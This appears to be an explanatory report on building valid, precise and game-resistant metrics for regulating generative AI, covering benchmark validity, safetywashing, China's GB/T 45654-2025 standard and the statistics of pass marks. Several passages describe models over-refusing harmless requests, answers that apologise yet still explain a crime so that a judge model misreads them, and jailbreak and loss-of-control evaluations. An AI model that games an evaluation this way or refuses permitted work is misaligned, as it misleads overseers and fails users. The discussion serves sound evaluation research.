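# Safety and performance metrics for generative AI that public funding or regulation can rest on

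## What a metric must do when law or public money depends on it

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, code or actions in response to a prompt. A metric is a rule that turns observations of such a model into a number, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. For a long time, mainly researchers used these numbers, to test whether a new method beat an old one, and a misleading number wasted some of their effort. Governments now want to base duties, limits and payments on these numbers, so a misleading one would do more harm.

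Most of the models that governments worry about are general-purpose, meaning that people can use them in many ways their developer did not specify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with task-specific systems, which developers build to predict one kind of outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Many of the existing tools for regulating AI date from when task-specific systems were the main concern.

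### How developers train and score a model

Training a general-purpose language model takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. Researchers track this stage with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.) The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for high-scoring behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

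Pretraining loss can miss differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had nearly equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

Researchers mostly compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score starts to matter legally once somebody sets a threshold, the value at which a duty, a limit or a payment takes effect. A threshold that a system must reach to be accepted is a pass mark. The score stands in for a quality the public cares about, such as safety, that nobody can observe directly. Measurement specialists call such a quality a construct and the score a proxy for it, and some proxies are poor.

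### Four public uses

Governments can use a metric to decide which models a rule covers. They usually set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This threshold is crude. Wang and colleagues note that it can miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute and include a harmless climate model. Some crudeness is tolerable, because coverage is only the first step of scrutiny. If a model is covered by mistake, its developer has to do unnecessary paperwork, which an exemption can fix, but a model missed by mistake avoids every test the rule would have required. This is a reason to set the threshold low, unless hundreds of harmless projects would then have to do the paperwork. A vague threshold is a more serious problem than a crude one, because developers need to know before training starts whether the duties will apply.

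Errors in a metric matter more when it decides whether a model passes. China sets numerical pass marks for public chatbots, and a regulator could, for example, send a model a thousand dangerous prompts and require it to refuse nearly all of them. A wrong result either puts a harmful product on the market with official approval or keeps a useful one off it. Which error is worse depends on the harm at stake (a recipe for a pathogen calls for more caution than a rude reply), so a regulator needs to decide how much of each error to accept before setting the pass mark. The test also needs more than one number, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

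A government, or the developers by agreement, might also use a metric to limit the speed of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Under the proposal's "common limits", as Kaplan summarises them, each developer would commit not to cross a given level of loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

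Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit an input instead, the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They would much rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than exempt one that speeds up progress. Still, they reject the simplest rule on that principle, which is to count everything an AI company does, because it would leave companies no exempt computing power for safety research and because they want to leave room for outside access to the models, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do. A metric used to measure the speed of progress can read five points too high every year and still give the right speed, but it will give the wrong speed if its scale drifts, even if each year's error is small.

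Finally, a metric can trigger a payment. Economists use the term "pull funding" for public money paid for results achieved, and a German proposal for AI safety prizes would work this way. Such payments can backfire, as they did in colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for every rat tail. People soon saw live rats without tails in the city, presumably left to breed, and some residents set up rat farms (University of Bonn, 2023).

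A prize for the top score can pay for luck even when every entrant is honest. If ten teams each submit a change that does nothing, and chance moves each test result by about two percentage points (one standard deviation), the best of the ten will look about three points better on average. Missing a real improvement also does harm, mostly by discouraging future entrants, but the money is still available for another round.

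### Why older methods of testing do not carry over directly

Societies already test dangerous products fairly well, but even successful regimes have kept revising what they measure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines. New drugs go through staged trials, and doctors and manufacturers report side effects once the public is taking them. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. With cars, attention moved from drivers' mistakes to "crashworthiness", how well the vehicle itself protects people, and Europe later extended the idea to protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

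Those regimes, though, covered products with reasonably clear purposes, even if people also use medicines and personal computers in ways nobody intended. Developers often design generative systems to be open-ended. Weidinger and colleagues think this open-endedness is why evaluators drift towards vague targets such as "general intelligence".

Single-purpose AI is a closer comparison. A lender testing a credit model can hold back the records of 10,000 past loans, let the model predict who repaid, and count the mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, this works because the target is obvious when the developer trained the model for exactly that task, evaluators can define the range of inputs the model will receive, and a second evaluator with the same data and metric can reproduce the result. One set of rules can also cover hiring, lending and tenant-screening systems, because they raise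 much the same worries about discrimination and explanation.

A general-purpose model poses different risks in different uses. The same model can produce unsuitable material when writing children's stories, invent facts or leak client information when drafting legal documents, and introduce security holes when writing code. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size and the compute behind it, which regulators can measure easily but which are of little help in assessing any particular harm. Legislators sometimes confuse general-purpose models with models built for a single task. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, whose definition of AI includes systems that generate content, but which requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A developer could disclose those factors for a credit model, but the requirement hardly makes sense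 for a chatbot.

A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single test run is only a sample of its behaviour. Some risks, such as a user's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, build up over weeks of conversation, and one-off questions will not reveal them. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review of work up to December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

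A score applies only to the version and configuration of the model that the evaluator tested. A car design stays much the same for years after approval, but a developer can update a model at any time, and customers can fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data) without knowing how the developer built the original. The public also usually uses a model through a product, in which a company has added instructions, filters, tools and rules about who gets access, so the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

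Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should mostly target applications and their consequences. They criticise California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Their argument is strong for everyday harms, since a hiring tool discriminates in a particular workplace against particular applicants. It is weaker for dangers that a model brings to any product built on it, such as help with building weapons. They do accept technical triggers where rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

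### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A metric that is sound when adopted can fail later because people respond to it. In the 1970s, central banks set money supply targets to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, with the worst breakdown among the chosen targets, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, half jokingly, that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* attributes the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

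*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted them would not reduce births, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a parallel conclusion from social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably got there first. Campbell argued that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, in the United States, a school programme paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Goodhart's remark applies to the scores,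 which became useless, while Campbell's also applies to the teaching, which got worse. Officials who have set a target are also under pressure to show success, and *Goodhart's law* warns that they may tolerate manipulation that they notice.

### Requirements for a public metric

A metric that law or public money depends on must be valid, precise, hard to game, comparable between developers, affordable, and open to challenge by those subject to it.

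Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) puts finding metrics closer to the true goal first among the problems to solve. For misinformation, an evaluator can check factual accuracy from a model's output, but needs studies with people to learn whether readers believe the falsehoods, and studies of the wider system to see how they spread. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining all three, so a law that scored accuracy alone and called the result "misinformation risk" would overstate what the score measures.

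A precise metric gives nearly the same result each time it is applied to an unchanged model. A model that refuses 91% of dangerous prompts in the long run can easily score 89% on one random set of 200 prompts and 93% on the next. If the pass mark is 90%, it fails the first test and passes the second by chance. A wide margin of error may be harmless for a model far from the pass mark, so regulators need to know the margin as well as the score.

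A metric resists gaming if it keeps its meaning when the people it binds try to get round it. Wang and colleagues point to the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops, which target one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops have commercially desirable traits and fall outside the rules, though they may be at least as risky as the crops the rules cover.

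A small technical detail can make a metric misleading when it is used to compare developers. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each developer divides text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one developer's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Under a common limit of 0.70, the second model would seem to be far past the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raises this objection to a naive comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion.

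Cost limits who can test and how often. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours. According to Weidinger and colleagues, a single run of HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their fees. The open models took 20,000 hours on specialised chips, equivalent to more than two years on one chip. A rule that requires a new test after every update multiplies the cost, and small developers will be the first to struggle to pay it.

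Anyone bound by a metric must also be able to contest the result. A developer denied a licence or a prize should be able to see how the evaluator reached the score and have someone else repeat the measurement. Westover and Sheffield ask for something similar when they want a definition on which reasonable experts would largely agree. But if a regulator publishes its test questions so that developers can contest their results, developers can also train on those questions. The regulator could instead publish the method and the scoring rule, keep the questions secret, and settle disputes by having an independent evaluator retest with new questions of the same kind.

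## Defining "safe" before measuring it

A developer can contest a score only if the regulator has stated what the score should show, and the word "safe" is too vague for that. It can mean that a model refuses dangerous requests, treats people of different races alike, tells the truth or stays under its operators' control, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Evaluators often don't specify which meaning they intend. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for going straight from a vague concept like "safety" to harmful prompts and tables of results, without settling what they are measuring.

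### From a word to a score

Social scientists have the same difficulty with abstract and disputed concepts, and *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends their method. An evaluator starts with the broad concept, defines it explicitly, builds a test that fits the definition and applies the test to get scores. The evaluator then checks whether the scores support the claim people want to make. Each step loses some of the original meaning. This would happen, for example, in testing whether a general-purpose model complies with a law that it must "not help with serious crime".

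The definition must specify which crimes are serious and what counts as help. A regulator might decide that an answer fails if it gives practical assistance, beyond what an hour of web searching would turn up, with an offence that carries at least five years in prison. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter format, in which the evaluator writes patterns with slots and lists the values each slot can take. Here the slots might be the offence, the kind of help and the stage of the crime. In either format, the five-year threshold excludes petty scams, even if a model makes a million of them possible. The definition also covers only single answers, so it misses a user who asks twenty innocent-looking questions and combines the answers.

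A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule consistently, but it has nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues also note growing doubts about the definition used in most studies of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards), which equates safety with refusing harmful requests.

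Next, the regulator needs something it can observe. Suppose it commissions 500 requests for help with crimes, 50 for each of ten kinds of crime, and records the model's answers. The requests will probably all be in one language, and each will probably be a single message that states its purpose openly, whereas a careful criminal would hide the purpose.

Experts are slow and expensive, so the regulator uses a second language model as a judge to score the answers. It labels 480 answers "refused" and 20 "helped", for a score of 96%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such a judge from an imaginary "oracle" that applies the definition without error, and the oracle's verdicts are the ones that matter. If experts went through all 500 answers, they might find that 12 of the 20 "helpful" answers were useless, and that 15 of the "refusals" opened with an apology and then explained the method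 anyway. The tested model would then have failed 23 times, for a true score of 95.4%. The judge's score is close to this only by luck, since the judge mislabelled 27 answers and missed 15 of the 23 real failures. The developer could raise the judge's score to 97.6% just by teaching the tested model to apologise before the other eight useful answers.

A single figure also doesn't show which kinds of request the model failed on. If all 23 failures concerned poisons, the model would have helped with nearly half of the 50 poison requests.

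### Matching the claim to the evidence

At this point the regulator knows roughly how often one version of the model refused 500 particular requests. Validity concerns whether that result supports the claim "does not help with serious crime". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) ties validity to the claim, quoting the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for a grand one.

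Their framework distinguishes claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly (such as accuracy on a given set of exam questions), from claims about a construct, such as reasoning or trustworthiness. It requires different kinds of evidence for each.

Content validity means the test covers what the claim covers. A crime test with no questions about human trafficking lacks content validity. Criterion validity means the score agrees with or predicts another result that people already have reason to trust. For the crime test, that result could come from a supervised trial in which volunteers try to plan a mock fraud with the model's help.

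Construct validity, the match between a score and the quality it is meant to measure, takes more work to show. Scores on the test's parts should relate to one another as the definition implies. The overall score should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality and differ from scores on tests of other qualities. If the models that refuse the most criminal requests also refuse the most requests of every other kind, the test is measuring general reluctance.

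The framework also includes external validity, which is whether the result holds in other settings, such as another language or a product with different instructions, and consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people act on the score.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example. To claim only that a model answers such questions accurately, an evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds elsewhere. To claim that the model would do well on other science exams, the evaluator should check GPQA scores against those exams. A claim of general reasoning ability would require separating reasoning from memorised knowledge, which the GPQA evidence they examined does not do. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) condenses the framework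 for policymakers into three questions: what exactly does a company claim, what did it test, and do the two match?

Criterion validity is the most persuasive kind of evidence for a regulator, and it is missing for some of the most serious risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this framework to evidence that AI systems might escape human control, but leaves out criterion validity because no gold-standard measure exists. A regulator could hope to compare a fraud score with fraud records, but for loss of control it has to rely on how well the test covers the definition and on whether different tests agree.

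### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Most benchmarks come with only part of this evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and used keywords, an automated screen and expert reading to select 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Then 29 specialists coded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

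About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". About 12% took their test items only from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. If a benchmark borrows questions from a maths exam that bans calculators, for example, its writers will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, and the score will not predict how well a model handles harder numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

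Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations that can serve as a checklist for a regulator's own test: define the target, keep unrelated skills out of the score, sample the tasks properly, examine any reused data, prepare for contamination (test questions turning up in training data), use statistics, study the errors, and explain why the score supports the claim. They acknowledge that their review leaves out the often influential benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most papers also had a single main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on a sample that two people coded.

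Safety benchmarks have further problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170, or 81%, test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. A further 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for unforeseen risks. About 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% test single exchanges. Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand.

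The 81% figure is a less serious problem for law than for research. A pass mark has to be based on predefined risks so that developers know what they must achieve. The problem arises if an official takes a pass to mean that the model is safe in general, and only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they cover and which they leave out.

Yu and colleagues are most critical of evaluators who treat a proxy as the real-world outcome. These evaluators use a written scenario to represent a harm, then a number to represent the model's behaviour in that scenario. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users encounter half as much abuse, because nobody has checked the scale against what users experience. Doubling a model's refusal rate on requests about fraud may likewise prevent very little fraud if the people it refuses use another model.

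### Severity and probability

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A pass-or-fail rate on a fixed list of prompts measures neither. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels.

As a first correction, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, taking the second share from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, which looks like a modest difference. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for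 sexual content, some 800 times as many. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Frequency alone would now make sexual content look like by far the larger problem, so the measure must also include severity. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million queries ask for help with fraud and one asks for help with a mass poisoning. Model A helps with 10% of the fraud requests and 1% of the poisoning requests, while Model B helps with 2% and 5%. A benchmark that averages the rates for the two crimes gives A a failure rate of 5.5% and B one of 3.5%, so B looks safer. But if one assisted fraud counts as one unit of harm and one assisted poisoning as 100,000, expected harm per million queries is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 units for A and 20 + 5,000 = 5,020 for B, so A is much safer. A is safer whenever a poisoning counts as more than 2,000 frauds,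 and testing cannot settle whether it should.

Somebody has to choose the weight, and a regulator that publishes only the final score hides that choice. Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* about the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objects that without a rigorous justification for such figures, a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its own system in a lower risk class.

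Full risk estimates are possible but rough. For copyright claims against a medium-sized service running GPT-4 Turbo, Yu and colleagues multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that try to jailbreak the model (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is around $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest order of magnitude, $10,000. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the same percentage error in any of the other four numbers would change the result just as much.

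### Whether a safety score measures anything besides capability

A safety score can be precise and well defined and still mostly track how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues devised a test for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weights that made the models' scores differ most. They then ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones about zero and reversed ones −100%. With five models, if only the top two swap places, the correlation is 90%.

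For comparison, scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and they oriented every score so that higher meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | Intended quality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
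| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Scores on roughly half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer can raise these scores by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Users may still benefit, for example when a model repeats fewer misconceptions. But the improvement would probably have happened anyway, so a government that paid for it would get little for its money.

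The choice of formula can determine the result. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it combines calibration with accuracy. A measure that isolates calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

Passing the test is weaker evidence about a benchmark than failing it. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that counted how often a model writes the word "hibiscus" would presumably pass, though it would not measure safety. A strongly negative correlation, as with WMDP, means that a developer cannot improve the score by making the model more capable, but also that a weak model scores well without any safety work.

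A newer study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these correlations are less stable than they look in a table. It covers four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. If the evaluator averages the model's success rates on the safe and the unsafe records, the score correlates with a general knowledge test at 0.71 (71% in the earlier notation). If the evaluator counts only the safe records that the model recognises as safe, the correlation from the same answers is 0.16. On the first nine models tested, that second correlation had been 0.85.

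R-Judge's official score has a worse defect, because it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 real models. Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The best AgentHarm score went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the group, which labelled almost every safe record in R-Judge as unsafe.

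Ren and colleagues had found moderately negative correlations for jailbreaks, but Wang, Han and colleagues found almost none across 21 models (0.08) and a modest positive one across 41 (0.34), although the difference between those last two results could be chance. They also found good evidence that AgentHarm measures something separate. After they adjusted for general knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with a different test of resistance to jailbreaks, as they should if both measure willingness to help with harm, though the plausible range was wide (0.17 to 0.97). With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02). A regulator that uses the safetywashing test should therefore include many models and repeat the test for each new generation.

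### Whether a model alone can be safe

Everything so far assumes that better definitions and tests could yield a meaningful safety score for a model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is largely a mistake for misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email can look like any other message about an urgent deadline. It is criminal because of the page behind the link, and the model that writes the email is never shown that page. The only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. On this view, the crime test above will inevitably pass models that help criminals who disguise their requests, and reward models that turn away honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

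They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two approaches: "upstream" safety is the study of a model's general dangers, such as an ability to evade human control, and "downstream" safety is the study of a system in its context of use.

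Much of the dispute depends on how much the model can know about what it is helping with. The phishing argument is strong for a chatbot that sees one request, but weaker for an agent that writes the email, builds the page and sends the link, because that agent can see the whole crime. A criminal can still divide the work between several agents, though. The argument also has little bearing on a model that might act against its operators with no criminal involved, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that it applies less strongly outside misuse.

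For many harms, a model's score is useful as one input to an estimate that also includes context, such as how many people use the model. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of this kind for American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mostly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health ministry could use the burden estimate to see where improvement would help the most teenagers. The estimate would make a poor pass mark, because a developer could meet it by losing users to a worse competitor.

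Even a test of the whole product can miss dangers that arise from interactions between products. Kasirzadeh points out that several models, each below a risk threshold, might together exceed it, for instance if an attacker combines them. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns that the results would be hard to apply to the real world and that simulation should not be the only safeguard.

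## Setting a pass mark and a sample size

After choosing what to measure, a regulator must decide what score is good enough and how many questions to ask. China's rules on both are unusually detailed. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public.

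### What the Chinese standard requires

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values, a heading that covers terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred as well as political offences such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. A passing score is therefore partly evidence of political conformity, and a foreign regulator could not take it as evidence of safety as that regulator defines it. But the testing method would work equally well with a different list.

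Assessors draw their questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 50 on each political, social and discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. Two smaller banks hold at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model must refuse and the other for questions it must not refuse. The second covers subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a service can't pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive. Whoever maintains the banks must update all three at least once a month.

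| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all listed risks |
| Generated content, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |
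| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items per type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. It matters in practice because of filing, which its introduction lists among its uses. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have to file with the local cyberspace authority, and 796 had completed the process by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a "dual filing", in which the provider also files its algorithm with the central regulator. A provider that wants a smooth filing therefore has good reason to meet the standard. But the Center for Security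 and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the text, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

The 90% mark applies to the average over all the risks, so a service can pass while failing every question on some of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on each of the seven violations of other people's rights, a service could fail all 140 and still score 93%. The standard also sets the number and coverage of the questions but not their difficulty, so two services can both score 92% even if one was tested on a much harder bank.

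### What chance does to a 90% mark

Suppose a service would give acceptable answers to 89% of an unlimited supply of such questions, and so ought to fail. In a random sample of 1,000 it will average 890 acceptable answers, but the count varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 10. The pass mark of 900 is only one standard deviation above the average, so the service will pass by luck about 17% of the time. A service with a true rate of 91% ought to pass, but it will fail about 12% of the time.

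The standard protects the public better than this, because a service has to reach 90% both when people judge the answers and when software does. If the two samples are independent and there are no grading mistakes, the 89% service passes both checks only about 3% of the time. But the 91% service now fails at least one of them 23% of the time. Requiring a second pass makes the test stricter but not much better at distinguishing the two services.

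A safety margin has the same effect, but the regulator chooses its size deliberately. The regulator decides how often it will tolerate passing a service that is exactly on the borderline, say 5% of the time, and then works out the pass mark that achieves this. With 1,000 questions, the pass mark is 916.

| True rate of the service | Passes if 900 of 1,000 needed | Passes if 916 of 1,000 needed | Passes if 9,050 of 10,000 needed |
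|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% | 96% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 93% | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With the margin, a developer needs a true rate of about 93% to be reasonably sure of passing a nominal 90% test. The developer can lower that requirement by paying for a longer test. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks from 1.6 points to half a point, and the 91% service nearly always passes. This seems fair, because the party that wants approval pays to reduce the uncertainty. It requires a larger question bank than China's minimum of 2,000, and a rule about retakes, since a weak service that can retake the test often enough will eventually pass by chance.

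Small samples cause the most problems when the pass mark is high. The Chinese refusal test uses 300 questions and a 95% pass mark, so a model that refuses only 93% of what it should refuse has about a 10% chance of passing.

### Showing that a failure is rare

A pass mark of 90% may be tolerable when the failures are rude or biased answers. When a failure means helping someone with a biological weapon, a regulator would want to know that failures are extremely rare. The usual evidence is a test in which the model never failed.

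If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,750 in total if one does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to papers from 1934 and 1983.

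Most safety benchmarks have too few prompts to show that a model's failure rate is very low. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 harmful requests, and a 59% chance on AdvBench, which has 520. The largest set of prompts in that review had 2,100. A perfect score on that set would show a failure rate below about 1 in 700, and a regulator should record that figure, not "0%".

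Companies' own reports of zero failures are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's report on Gemini, the number of attempts allowed ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the task. These counts can't go straight into the rule of three, which assumes independent trials. A reported "0%" may also be rounded, since two failures in 500 come to 0.4%. These examples don't show how common such reporting is, but a public rule could easily avoid the problem by requiring the number of trials, the number of failures and how the evaluator chose the tasks.

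Testing alone is impractical for showing the low failure rates that some industries demand. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove mathematically that a program works on 99% of its inputs, they only need to test the rest, and the number falls to 30 million. It is hard to see how to produce such a proof for a chatbot's answers.

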